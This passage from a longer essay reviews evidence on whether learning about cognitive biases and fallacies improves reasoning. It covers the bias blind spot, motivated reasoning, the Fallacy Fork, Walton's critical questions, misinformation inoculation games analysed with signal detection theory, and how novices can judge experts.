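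Dube and colleagues found that trained officers were as active as before and less likely to get injured, which makes it less plausible that they produced those figures by avoiding difficult situations. But the figures don't show which decisions improved. Some of the arrests that officers no longer made may have been justified, and nobody knows how often the trained officers' first impressions were right.

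### How close the tests come to everyday decisions

| Study | Did anything prompt people to use the training? | What depended on their decisions? | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop and colleagues | A familiar kind of test, sent by the researchers | Nothing | Students who had chosen other courses |
| Sellier and colleagues | Nothing obvious | A class exercise | Students who hadn't yet played |
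| Heerma van Voss and colleagues | The session they had just attended | Nothing | None |
| Chang and colleagues | A contest that asked for probabilities | A public prediction and a ranking | Untrained forecasters, assigned at random |
| Dube and colleagues | Nothing obvious | Arrests, injuries and the use of force | Untrained officers, assigned at random |

The effects are largest where the test most resembles the training. Bishop's course had an effect of 2.01 on a question in a format the students would meet again, while the Paris game had an effect of about 0.33 on an unannounced case. The courses differ too much for this comparison to prove that effects shrink as the task becomes less familiar, but that is the obvious thing to expect.

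Only the Chicago trial tested decisions with real stakes and no obvious prompt to use the training, and it trained people for a single job. An officer who has learned to consider a second reason why a man might reach into his jacket may be no better than anyone else at judging a medical claim or a mortgage. The popular claim is that training gives people a general ability they use in every part of life, and the best evidence for that still comes from questionnaires, a class exercise and a forecasting contest.

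## Whether people apply what they know about bias to themselves

Knowing about a bias can help people correct their own thinking only if they suspect that their thinking needs correcting, and most people are quicker to suspect this of others than of themselves.

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, calling each one an "effect" or a "tendency" so that it wouldn't sound shameful. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Students at a leading university might be right to think they reason better than most Americans, so the researchers asked 30 other students to compare themselves with their classmates. They rated themselves at 5.05 and their classmates at 5.85, a smaller gap.

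The students did, however, think themselves at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. People find out about these failings. Someone who promised a manuscript for September and is still writing it in November will almost certainly notice the mistake, but someone who overrates a good-looking applicant gets no similar sign of the error.

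Vanity could also explain this pattern. Pronin and colleagues surveyed 76 travellers at San Francisco airport about 16 biases, and the ones that are hard to notice in oneself were mostly also the ones that look worst. The travellers' claims to be less biased than others correlated more strongly with how bad a bias looks (0.70) than with how hard it is to notice (0.42).

Ratings like these can't show that any particular person is wrong, because some people really are less biased than average. Pronin and colleagues therefore tested people who had just shown a bias. They asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 thought it would rate them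 less favourably. The other 60 thought their ratings were accurate or too modest. If about half of the 91 were really better than average, at least 15 of those 60 must have been wrong.

In the last study, 20 pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence. The researchers gave one student in each pair a made-up good score and the other a made-up bad one. In 15 pairs, the student with the good score rated the test as more valid than the other student did. The students in these pairs then read about the tendency to judge a test by how well one did on it, and saw both partners' answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the influence of the score on their partner's opinion at 4.30 and on their own at 3.57. Nearly all of this difference came from the students with good scores, who thought that a bad score had influenced their partner's criticism of the test but that their own score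 had little influence on their praise of it.

### Why people miss their own biases

According to the usual explanation, people judge themselves by introspection and others by behaviour. A manager may wonder whether an applicant's looks influenced her decision. She searches her memory for any sign that they did, finds none, and decides that they didn't. She can't search a colleague's memory, so she notices that he has hired the best-looking applicant three times running. But biases mostly work outside awareness, so she would probably have found nothing even if she was biased, and her search is almost no evidence either way.

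Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, adds that people are convinced they see things as they are, and so infer that anyone who disagrees with them must have a distorted view.

*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with 653 and 404 people, that tested introspection against two other explanations. One is that people who claim to be less biased are right. The other is that the wording of the question produces the result. Researchers tell participants that people show a certain tendency, then ask about the average respondent. On this explanation, participants repeat what they have just heard about people in general, but have been told nothing about themselves.

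The experiments gave only weak support to the introspection explanation. In 2007, Pronin and Matthew Kugler found that people said they relied more on introspection when judging themselves and more on how people generally behave when judging others. Mandel's participants said they relied more on general behaviour in both cases, though the difference was smaller when they judged themselves. How much they favoured introspection for themselves explained only about 1% of the variation in their blind spots. But this isn't a very good test, because it asks people to report how they think, and according to the theory they do that badly.

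Mandel and colleagues think the wording explanation fits the results best. In the first experiment, 74% of people gave others an average rating above the middle of the scale, while 50% gave themselves one. Their ratings of themselves also varied more. But a blind spot with any cause would tend to put more ratings of others than of oneself above the middle. Ratings of oneself should vary more anyway, because participants differ from one another and there is only one average respondent.

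The students in Pronin's first survey also rated one of their parents and thought the parent no more biased than themselves, which fits the wording explanation better. The results from the pairs who took the fake test count against that explanation, because each student was judging a particular stranger's answers. A more direct experiment would leave out the statement that people in general show the tendency. If the blind spot then disappeared, it would matter much less outside the laboratory.

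### Whether less biased people know it

The remaining explanation, that people who think they are less biased are right, has the least support. In 2012, the psychologists Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich compared students' blind spots with their test scores, habits of thought and performance on classic bias problems. According to Mandel and colleagues' summary, students who scored higher on measures of cognitive sophistication had somewhat larger blind spots. But the size of a student's blind spot for a bias was generally unrelated to how strongly the student showed that bias.

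The New Yorker reported a study by West and his colleagues under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on LessWrong, points out that this gets the study wrong. West and his colleagues found that intelligence doesn't reduce the bias blind spot, but they also noted that more intelligent people show most other biases less.

Later results are mixed. Mandel and colleagues found a small positive correlation (0.20) between reasoning ability and the blind spot in both experiments. In the first, better reasoners rated themselves as less biased, while in the second they rated others as more biased. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, found that people who did better on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem had slightly smaller blind spots.

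Scopelliti and colleagues measured the blind spot using 14 biases in 661 American adults. About 85% rated themselves as less biased than the average American by more than chance would easily explain, and only one person rated themselves as more biased by that much. In a group of 100, the size of the blind spot was unrelated to performance on six kinds of decision task, just as blind spot and confirmation bias scores were uncorrelated among the national risk analysts. So how biased people think they are seems to have very little to do with how biased they are.

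This makes it harder to interpret the results of training that reduces the blind spot, as the Pittsburgh detective game did. The scores are based on how people rate themselves, so a player may have learned to give himself the same rating as everyone else without getting any better at noticing his own mistakes.

The blind spot may still affect how people treat advice. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to guess the weights of 30 household objects, showed them another person's guess for each, and let them revise their own. People with fairly small blind spots moved about 22% of the way towards the other guess, and people with fairly large ones about 16%. This suggests that people who feel unusually free of bias are slightly less willing to learn from others.

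Scopelliti and colleagues also tested whether the bias blind spot makes training less effective. They randomly assigned 297 people to read a short article about either the fundamental attribution error or an unrelated topic, then asked them nine questions that tested for that error. The relevant article reduced errors by about 30% overall, but had less effect on people with large blind spots.

Their figures suggest another explanation, which is that people with large blind spots may have improved less because they had fewer errors to correct. Among people who read the unrelated article, those with larger blind spots made fewer errors, so their belief that they were less biased than others was partly justified for this one bias. The reported analysis implies about six errors out of nine for someone who rated themselves as biased as others, and about four for someone who rated themselves three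 points less biased on the seven-point scale. With the relevant article, both would make about three and a half.

### How knowing about biases could do harm

People can learn about a bias and still fail to notice it in themselves. In his essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that this knowledge can even make their thinking worse.

Yudkowsky once told his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He then quickly added that she should apply this to herself too, and not just to people she disagreed with. She was delighted and said she would use it all the time. An acquaintance who learned about overconfidence said that experts couldn't be trusted, then made a complicated and doubtful forecast of his own. Yudkowsky also told him that clever people can argue themselves into error. The next time Yudkowsky said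 something the man disliked, the man accused him of doing this without pointing to a specific flaw.

Yudkowsky uses the term "Fully General Counterargument" for an objection that someone can make to any claim. Because it applies equally to true and false claims, it gives no reason to think that a particular claim is false.

Suppose Martin dislikes his town's new 20 mph speed limit and has just read about confirmation bias. A friend shows him a council study in which injuries fell after the change. Martin replies that the council wanted the limit to work, so it found what it was looking for. This is a reasonable worry. The next day, he sees a study by a motorists' association that used the same method and found no benefit, and he forwards it to his friend. The association wanted its result just as much as the council did, but this time Martin doesn't think of confirmation bias. Before he had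 heard of the bias, he would have had to find a fault in the council's study or admit that he couldn't.

Suppose Martin began by thinking it equally likely that the limit works and that it doesn't, and that each study, taken at face value, makes its own conclusion three times as likely relative to the other. If he accepted both studies or dismissed both, he would be back where he started. By dismissing only the council's, he reaches odds of 3 to 1 that the limit doesn't work, or 75%. After three such pairs of studies, the odds are:

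3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96%

A neighbour who likes the limit and dismisses only the motorists' studies will be 96% sure of the opposite. Both people have seen the same evenly balanced evidence, and each can attribute the other's opinion to bias.

They have also become less accurate. On the Brier score used in the forecasting tournaments, lower is better, and someone who stays at 50% scores 0.5. Martin and his neighbour can't both be right, and their scores average about 0.93.

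Treating two studies differently is sometimes reasonable. If the association had a history of inventing figures, Martin would be right to trust the council more. He is wrong because he has no such reason and dismisses one study on grounds that apply equally to both.

In the discussion of the essay on LessWrong, a reader described a review of Tetlock's book on political experts. The reviewer had explained at length how badly the experts predict, and then concluded that people should think for themselves. The reader asked why someone who knows less than the experts should expect to do better. Yudkowsky replied that the error is applying the lesson only to conclusions one dislikes, which he thought far worse than not applying it at all.

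Another reader had met people who could find a bias on each side of any question. They treated the two sides as equally biased and kept their original opinion, without asking which bias was larger.

As a remedy, Yudkowsky tries never to mention overconfidence until he has explained that people are less critical of arguments they like, and how intelligence can make this worse. This seems sensible, but he offers no evidence that it works.

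### What happens to people who know more

Besides his anecdotes, Yudkowsky relies on *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006), which reports two experiments on how people evaluate arguments about gun control and affirmative action. People with strong opinions rated arguments for their own side as stronger, even when the researchers encouraged them to be objective. They put more effort into attacking opposing arguments, and when they could choose what to read, they looked for sources that supported their views. Taber and Lodge report that these habits strengthened people's opinions, especially among those who started with the strongest opinions and those who knew the most about politics.

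Rating an opposing argument as weaker can be reasonable. Someone who reads that water boils at 50°C in an ordinary kitchen should suspect the thermometer, because she already has good evidence that water boils at a much higher temperature. It is harder to justify becoming more extreme in one's views after reading a balanced set of arguments.

The larger problem for Yudkowsky's argument is that these people knew about politics, not about biases. Someone who knows how a gun law works can raise specific objections, some of them good, but knowing the definition of confirmation bias may not have the same effect.

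The law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested a different ability, skill with numbers, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They showed about 1,100 Americans a table of results. For some participants, the table was about a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash got better for 75% of the people who used the cream and 84% of those who didn't, so people did better without it. The cream can seem to work because the biggest number in the table, 223, is the number of users who improved. Other participants saw the columns swapped, which reverses the correct conclusion. Others saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a gun law on crime.

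People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem, whatever their politics. On the gun problem, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who weren't. Kahan's explanation is that people who can do the calculation accept their first impression if they like it and calculate if they don't, while people who can't do the calculation don't have this choice.

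Later studies have not supported this. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Emil Persson and colleagues fixed their analysis in advance and repeated the experiment on a large scale. They found that people's answers leaned towards their politics, but found no good evidence that the lean increased with numerical skill in the way Kahan's theory predicts. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative sample of Americans.

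Intelligence seems to make little difference either. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviews research on myside bias, a close relative of confirmation bias, and reports that the size of this bias has very little relation to intelligence.

### Failing to help, dividing people and misleading them

Three claims about people who know more are easy to confuse: that their knowledge doesn't make them fairer to the other side, that it drives them further apart, and that it makes them wrong more often.

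The claim that general ability doesn't make people fairer is well supported by work on intelligence and by large studies of numerical skill. But training is different from general ability, and some training does reduce some biases.

The evidence that knowledge increases disagreement is much weaker. Taber and Lodge's experiments support the claim for political knowledge, but the best-known evidence for numerical skill has not held up. Even if it had, more disagreement wouldn't show that knowledge makes people less accurate. If two people share a mistaken belief and one of them corrects it, they disagree more but are more accurate on average. In Kahan's experiment, numerical skill helped people on the skin cream problem, and on the gun problem when they liked the answer. Disagreement increased because skill helped some people more than others, not because it made people worse at reading tables.

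There is almost no evidence that learning about biases makes people less accurate, apart from stories like Yudkowsky's. The best evidence suggests the opposite. Chang and colleagues tested training that covered biases and found that it made forecasters more accurate. But those forecasters wanted a good score, and inventing an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence would have lowered it. Martin faces no penalty for being wrong about the speed limit, and he gets to win an argument with his friend.

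No published trial seems to have tested Yudkowsky's warning directly, by randomly teaching some people about biases and then measuring whether they use the knowledge one-sidedly. Scopelliti's experiment randomly assigned people to read about a bias, but it measured only whether they showed that bias themselves. *Educating for Democracy in a Partisan Age*, which uses a national survey of Americans aged 15 to 27, says educational researchers have rarely examined whether schools can counter partisan bias.

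Such a trial wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could teach half of a group about confirmation bias, then show everyone pairs of studies like Martin's, with the same method and opposite results, and count how often people objected to the study they liked and to the one they didn't. Suppose untrained people object to 30% of the studies they like and 50% of those they don't. If trained people objected to 30% and 70%, Yudkowsky would be right. If they objected to 50% and 70%, the course would have made them more suspicious of both kinds of study but no less fair. If they objected to 45% and 50%, they would have begun to apply what they had learned to their own side.

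## Whether knowing the fallacies helps people spot bad arguments

Martin dismissed the council's study by accusing the council of bias, without finding anything wrong with the study's reasoning. Someone who has learned the fallacies should be able to point to a particular step in an argument and explain what is wrong with it, which would be a fairer way to disagree. This works only if bad arguments have features that people can learn to recognise from a list.

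### How deference became a fallacy

Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations* contains the first known list of fallacies. Six of the thirteen depend on language (such as using one word in two senses) and seven don't (such as assuming what one is trying to prove). The list doesn't include the appeal to authority.

The appeal to authority gets its traditional name, *argumentum ad verecundiam*, from Locke's *Essay*. It is one of four ways of arguing that Locke described, and it consists of citing people of great learning and reputation so that an opponent who disagrees looks arrogant. *Verecundia* means modesty or shyness, and Battersby thinks the phrase could reasonably mean "inappropriate deference". Locke objected that if I keep quiet out of respect for a famous man, my silence doesn't show that he is right. That is true, but the man's opinion may still be evidence.

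Textbook writers later put Locke's phrase on their lists of fallacies. In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin complained that they kept repeating much the same list without any real theory of what was wrong with the arguments on it. He called the usual treatment "debased, worn-out and dogmatic". If he was right, textbook writers had largely relied on earlier writers for their warning against appeals to authority.

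Some textbooks accept an appeal to authority if the claim belongs to a field of knowledge in which the person cited is a recognised expert. According to Battersby, some add that the expert shouldn't be biased, that other experts should agree, and that a more eminent expert makes the argument stronger. He objects to the last two conditions. If disagreement made every appeal to an expert fallacious, a patient whose doctors disagreed would have to ignore them all. Eminence may matter when an engineer judges for herself why a particular bridge collapsed, but it matters much less when she explains the general theory of stress, because she is then reporting what her discipline accepts, which any competent lecturer could do. A famous researcher might even explain it less well if she has her own theory to defend.

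### Why clear fallacies are hard to find

Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) argue in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* that the problem goes beyond badly chosen conditions. In the dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork, hardly anyone commits a fallacy if it is defined strictly, but a loose definition includes many good arguments.

Their first example is *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, the mistake of concluding that one event caused another because it came first. Strictly defined, the fallacy is to infer that A *must* have caused B merely because B followed A. This is clearly invalid, but almost nobody argues like this, since even superstitious people don't think an event causes everything that follows it.

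On a looser definition, the person infers that A *probably* caused B. People do this all the time, and they are often right. A woman who eats wild mushrooms and feels sick a few hours later has good reason to blame the mushrooms. She would have less reason if she were on a plane and prone to airsickness. A man who credits a homeopathic pill with curing his cold has very little reason, because colds go away by themselves and the pill contains nothing likely to help. These inferences all have the same form. Telling the good ones from the bad takes knowledge of mushrooms, planes and colds, which a definition of the fallacy doesn't include.

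The same happens with the *ad hominem* argument, which attacks the person instead of the claim. Funding from a drug company is a reason to check a researcher's study more carefully, but it doesn't prove that the study is wrong. An expert's word is often a good reason to believe something, though it isn't proof either.

When critics insisted that fallacies are everywhere, Boudry replied that they had given hardly any real examples. Hruschka and Appel give one in *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news*. In 2015, Donald Trump criticised Ford's plan to build a plant in Mexico by predicting that illegal immigrants would drive the cars over the border and probably end up stealing them. Hruschka and Appel call this a slippery slope, a chain of consequences with no evidence that one leads to the next. The argument is bad, but someone who predicted that the plant would bring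 more lorries to the border would also be arguing from consequences, and would probably be right. The two predictions differ in how well the evidence about plants and borders supports them.

A reader of Boudry's 2026 essay in Persuasion, *The Fallacy Fallacy*, raised a better objection. People can claim far too much without claiming certainty. For example, journalists report that children do better when their parents are firm but supportive, and imply that the parenting is the cause. But well-behaved children may be easier to raise in this way, or the parents may have passed on genes that help. "Correlation is not causation" is a useful reminder here because it prompts people to look for other explanations, although it can't show whether there are any.

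Knowing the labels can also let people dismiss an argument without examining it. Boudry and colleagues report that when someone cites the consensus of an expert panel, climate change deniers call it *ad populum* (an appeal to popularity). A critic of evolution used a list of fallacies that the astronomer Carl Sagan had published to help people resist nonsense to accuse evolutionary biologists of appealing to authority. Nearly every argument resembles some fallacy, so someone who knows enough labels can find an excuse to reject almost any conclusion. Yudkowsky described the same danger in learning about biases.

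### Questions instead of labels

The philosopher Douglas Walton wanted people to ask questions about an argument before they condemned it. He described common types of argument and gave each a set of *critical questions*. On his account, an argument from expert opinion gives a provisional reason to believe something, which fails if the person making the argument can't answer a relevant question satisfactorily. In *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997), he lists six questions, which come to this:

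1. How credible is this person as an expert?
2. Is the claim in the person's own field?
3. What exactly did the person say, and does it imply the claim?
4. Is the person trustworthy?
5. Do other experts agree?
6. What evidence does the person have?

The footballer who recommends a vitamin pill fails the second question. A pharmacist passes it, but the fourth question matters if she owns the company that makes the pill. An advertisement fails the third question if it turns "we found no sign of harm in 20 people" into "scientists say it is safe".

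A question, unlike a label, can have an answer that supports the argument. But some of these questions are much harder for a novice than others. Anyone can find out that a footballer never studied medicine, but judging a pharmacist's evidence requires much of the pharmacist's knowledge. Walton's list also includes no rule for combining the answers when, for example, a well-qualified expert has a small financial interest and most but not all of her colleagues agree with her.

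Boudry and colleagues similarly complain that when theorists have to separate fallacious arguments from good ones, they can do little more than warn against putting too much weight on an argument. But their own advice is close to Walton's. If someone mentions an opponent's funding, Boudry and colleagues suggest asking how it bears on the claim, without accusing anyone of a fallacy. The person may then give a good reason for the remark, withdraw it or reveal that they had no good reason for it.

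The Dutch theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst say that people commit a fallacy when they break the rules that help a discussion resolve a disagreement. This definition works well when someone keeps assuming the point in dispute. Boudry and colleagues object that candidates in a presidential debate aren't trying to resolve their disagreement, so the definition either doesn't apply or makes most of what the candidates say fallacious. It also misses errors people make without discussing them with anyone, such as wrongly crediting a pill with curing a cold.

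### How strong an argument from ignorance is

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007), use probability theory to measure how strong such arguments are. One argument they analyse is the *argument from ignorance*, which concludes that something is false because nobody has found evidence for it, as in "The test found no harm, so the drug is safe."

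Suppose the drug is equally likely to be safe or harmful before the test. Let *s* be the share of harmful drugs in which the test finds harm, and *f* the share of safe drugs in which it finds harm by mistake. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the drug is safe is:

*P*(safe) = (1 − *f*) ÷ [(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)]

Suppose *f* is 5%. If the test detects 90% of harmful drugs, the probability is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. If it detects only 20% of them, the probability is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%, which is barely higher than before the test. So an argument with the same words and form can be strong or almost worthless, depending on how well the test detects harmful drugs.

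| | Test detects 90% of harmful drugs | Test detects 20% of harmful drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the drug is safe if the test finds no harm | 90% | 54% |
| Probability that the drug is harmful if the test finds harm | 95% | 80% |

The second row may explain why people say that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. A poor test gives fairly good evidence when it finds something but almost none when it doesn't. The starting probability also matters. If only one such drug in five is safe, this one is still only 70% likely to be safe after the good test finds nothing.

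Boudry and colleagues give real examples. Some patients in therapy "recovered" memories of satanic cults that killed babies. Nobody found bodies or noticed any babies missing, and such murders would almost certainly have left traces, so the memories were probably false. Creationists use the same form of argument when they say evolution can't have happened because fossils of some intermediate species are missing. But animals rarely become fossils, so we should expect many gaps even if evolution happened.

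An appeal to authority works the same way, with an expert in place of the test. Suppose an independent scientist would call 95% of safe drugs safe, but also 10% of harmful ones. If she says this drug is safe, the probability that it is safe is again about 90%. A consultant paid by the manufacturer might call 95% of safe drugs safe, but also 90% of harmful ones. His word raises the probability only from 50% to 51%. A textbook might call it an *ad hominem* argument to point out who pays him, but it may be the most useful thing to say.

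The formula is limited because people rarely know these percentages and can choose ones that suit them. Choosing a reference class poses a similar problem. But the formula at least makes clear that they should be arguing about how likely the test was to find harm if there was any.

According to Boudry and colleagues, Hahn and Oaksford's experiments suggest that people reliably tell strong and weak versions of these arguments apart, largely in line with probability theory. If so, people without training already have some of the skill a fallacy course is meant to teach. A course that taught them to reject every argument of a certain form would make them worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

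### What happens when people learn the fallacies

Hruschka and Appel tested a lesson on fallacies with 116 German undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, spent about 30 minutes reading about five fallacies: the straw man (distorting an opponent's argument), the loaded question, begging the question, false cause and the slippery slope. They also received questions to ask about each fallacy and took a quiz with feedback. The other half had a similar lesson on fake news.

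About a week later, the students who had learned about fallacies were much better at spotting and explaining them, with an effect size of 1.07. But they had just answered quiz questions about the lesson, which probably refreshed their memories. The score also counted only the bad arguments, so students lost nothing for calling the test's three good arguments fallacious, and the result doesn't show how well they told good arguments from bad. They did have to explain what was wrong with each bad argument, which is hard to do just by being suspicious of every argument.

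The students also rated the accuracy of six real and six fake news stories on a seven-point scale. The gap between their ratings of real and fake stories was about 1.1 points in the fallacy group and 1.3 in the fake news group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. There was no untrained group, so both lessons may have helped or neither may have.

Students who were better at spotting fallacies were also better at telling real news from fake (a correlation of 0.37). Hruschka and Appel take this as evidence that the lesson on fallacies helped students judge the news by improving their reasoning. But careful students may be good at both, and researchers can't randomly assign students to be good at spotting fallacies. Students who spotted more fallacies gave real news higher ratings but didn't rate fake news significantly lower, so there is no sign that they distrusted everything. The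 fallacy group gave both kinds of story slightly higher ratings than the fake news group did.

In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker tested a lesson about a fallacious appeal to authority. Psychologists call such a lesson *inoculation* because it shows people a weak dose of a misleading technique before they meet it at full strength. The researchers showed Americans a petition in which thousands of supposed experts rejected human-caused climate change. By itself, the petition made strong supporters of free markets less likely to accept that humans cause climate change. It did not have this effect on people who had first read how the tobacco industry used fake experts.

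This result is mildly encouraging, because a lesson that made people suspicious of all experts would probably have made them doubt climate scientists too. But the experiment didn't ask people to judge a petition signed by real experts, and someone who had learned to distrust long lists of scientists would have resisted the misleading petition just as well.

Not every lesson works so well. *Can video lectures on enthymemes improve adult learners' critical thinking* (2024) tested lectures on arguments with unstated premises. It calls its own material "a kind of counterexample of what should be done" and suggests more interactive teaching.

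In *Why Fallacies Don’t Exist (except in textbooks)* (2026), Boudry recalls an exercise, which he has since stopped using, that asked students to find fallacies in newspaper articles and political debates. The students "turned paranoid", saw fallacies everywhere and stopped engaging with the arguments. When he checked, most of the fallacies they reported were not fallacies. He admits that the exercise was partly to blame, because students who can't find what their teacher has asked for will lower their standards.

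The founder of the School of Thought, a non-profit whose free materials on fallacies and biases have reached about 30 million people, has also had a change of mind. The founder still thinks the lists often help people reflect on their own thinking, but has seen people cite fallacies to shut a conversation down, and suspects knowing about a bias does very little to reduce it. The founder now thinks teaching should start with people's motives and mindset. This is a notable concession from someone who spent years promoting the lists, but like Boudry's view it is an impression. Neither of them compared people who had learned the fallacies with similar people who hadn't.

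### Better judgement or more suspicion

Someone can catch more false claims by getting better at telling them from true ones (*discrimination*) or just by calling more things false. *Signal detection theory*, which researchers developed from work on radar operators, separates the two. A common measure of discrimination is:

*d*′ = *z*(share of false posts rejected) − *z*(share of true posts rejected)

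Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose someone judges 20 false posts and 20 true ones before a lesson. The table shows her results before the lesson and two possible results after it.

| | False posts rejected | True posts rejected | Correct judgements (out of 40) | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 12 | 4 | 28 | 1.09 |
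| After, if she is only more suspicious | 15 | 7 | 28 | 1.06 |
| After, if she discriminates better | 15 | 4 | 31 | 1.52 |

A researcher who counted only the false posts would report the same success in both cases.

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) applied this theory to two popular online games, Go Viral! and Bad News. In Bad News, players act as producers of fake news and try to win followers with techniques such as emotional language, conspiracy theories and discrediting opponents. Earlier studies had reported that the games helped people spot misinformation, but some left the ratings of true news out of their main analysis or didn't report them at all.

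Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data from five papers. They measured discrimination from the full range of people's ratings, which requires fewer assumptions than *d*′. Compared with people who played Tetris or nothing, players improved in discrimination by an effect size of only 0.08, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while their general suspicion rose by 0.41.

Concluding that there was no improvement because the analysis found none is an argument from ignorance, and its strength depends on how likely the analysis was to detect an improvement. The figures imply a 95% interval for discrimination from about −0.2 to almost 0.4, which includes a benefit as large as the 0.26 that Swaryandini and colleagues found for bias training. The evidence that the games made people more suspicious is stronger than the evidence that they had no other effect.

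In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of students at a Canadian university each repeated one of the original experiments, with 353 participants in total and more true posts than before. Playing Bad News reduced belief in false posts by 0.58 standard deviations and in true posts by 0.51. The data favoured no effect on players' ability to tell true posts from false ones by about eight to one. But three-quarters of the posts were false, so becoming more suspicious was a reasonable response to this test.

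Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested short videos instead of games. The videos covered five techniques, including two standard fallacies, *ad hominem* attacks and false dichotomies (presenting two options as if there were no others). In six randomised studies with 6,464 people, viewers got better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. When the researchers ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, viewers recognised a technique about 5% more often, which is a small effect, though the advertising was cheap. The YouTube test measured only recognition of the techniques, so it can't show whether viewers had become more suspicious of honest posts.

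Even studies that include true posts can mislead if, as Higham and colleagues warn, they measure discrimination by the gap between average ratings of true and false items. Suppose a man believes 98% of true posts and 50% of false ones, then becomes more suspicious without discriminating any better. Under signal detection theory, he might now believe 93% and 31%. The gap has grown from 48 points to 62, so he seems to have improved, although his *d*′ is still about 2. He was so sure of most true posts that extra suspicion changed his mind about only a few of them.

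The largest analysis so far, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that games and videos both improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. This is much more evidence than Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had, and it makes it harder to argue that the training just teaches distrust.

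The psychologist Tom Stafford is more inclined to believe in the training since this analysis, but he still has doubts. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, he points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group, which includes Sander van der Linden, who helped create Bad News. If the experiments share a flaw, adding more of them doesn't remove it. Stafford also cites a 2024 study by a separate team, Hoes and colleagues, which found that such training made people more sceptical but no better at telling true information from false.

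One possible flaw is the choice of test items. In the first large study of Bad News, the researchers wrote the false items to illustrate techniques from the game and took the true ones from real news. Players could do well on such a test just by recognising the techniques. Outside the test, someone who judged claims this way would reject a true flood warning written in emotional language and accept a false medical claim presented calmly with figures. A better test would include true and false items that use the same technique, much as Bishop's course tested students on good and bad versions of the same argument.

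## Whether people can learn whom to trust

A true flood warning and a false one can use the same words. They differ in who issued them, which a reader can often check without knowing anything about rivers. If people could learn to check sources well, they would not have to choose between working everything out themselves and taking anyone's word for it.

People who follow Huemer's advice to believe what most experts think still need to judge whom to trust. But a patient who can't judge a diagnosis also seems unable to judge whether a doctor is good at diagnosing. The puzzle goes back at least to Plato, whose Socrates wondered whether a person can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

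### Five kinds of evidence about experts

In *Experts* (2001), Goldman imagines a novice choosing between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials, signs of bias, and past record. These kinds of evidence overlap with Walton's questions about expert opinion.

A novice listening to two economists debate usually can't check their premises, but she may notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first has greater expertise, even if she can't tell whether the answers are good. He warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every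 time, unless the experts also debate well.

Counting the experts on each side seems safer, but the count means little if they copy one another. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert would accept it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. If she accepts it, the odds that it is true are 4 to 1. When a second expert agrees with her, the odds become:

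4 × (chance he agrees with her if the claim is true ÷ chance he agrees with her if it is false)

| The second expert | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Copies the first 40% of the time, whatever the truth | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Checks the first expert's reasoning | 90% | 45% | 89% |
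| Investigates independently | 80% | 20% | 94% |

Goldman argues that copied opinions add no evidence, so he wouldn't side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle has at least one kind of exception. If a follower compared several doctors' results before choosing whom to follow, his choice is some evidence that the one he chose is good.

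The novice still has to find out how independent the experts are. Goldman thinks a novice can often presume that scientists are partly independent, because they criticise one another's work. Levy answers that scientists also rely on one another all the time, and rightly, so only someone with detailed knowledge of a field can tell when they do it too much. People who reject climate science exploit this difficulty by calling the consensus groupthink.

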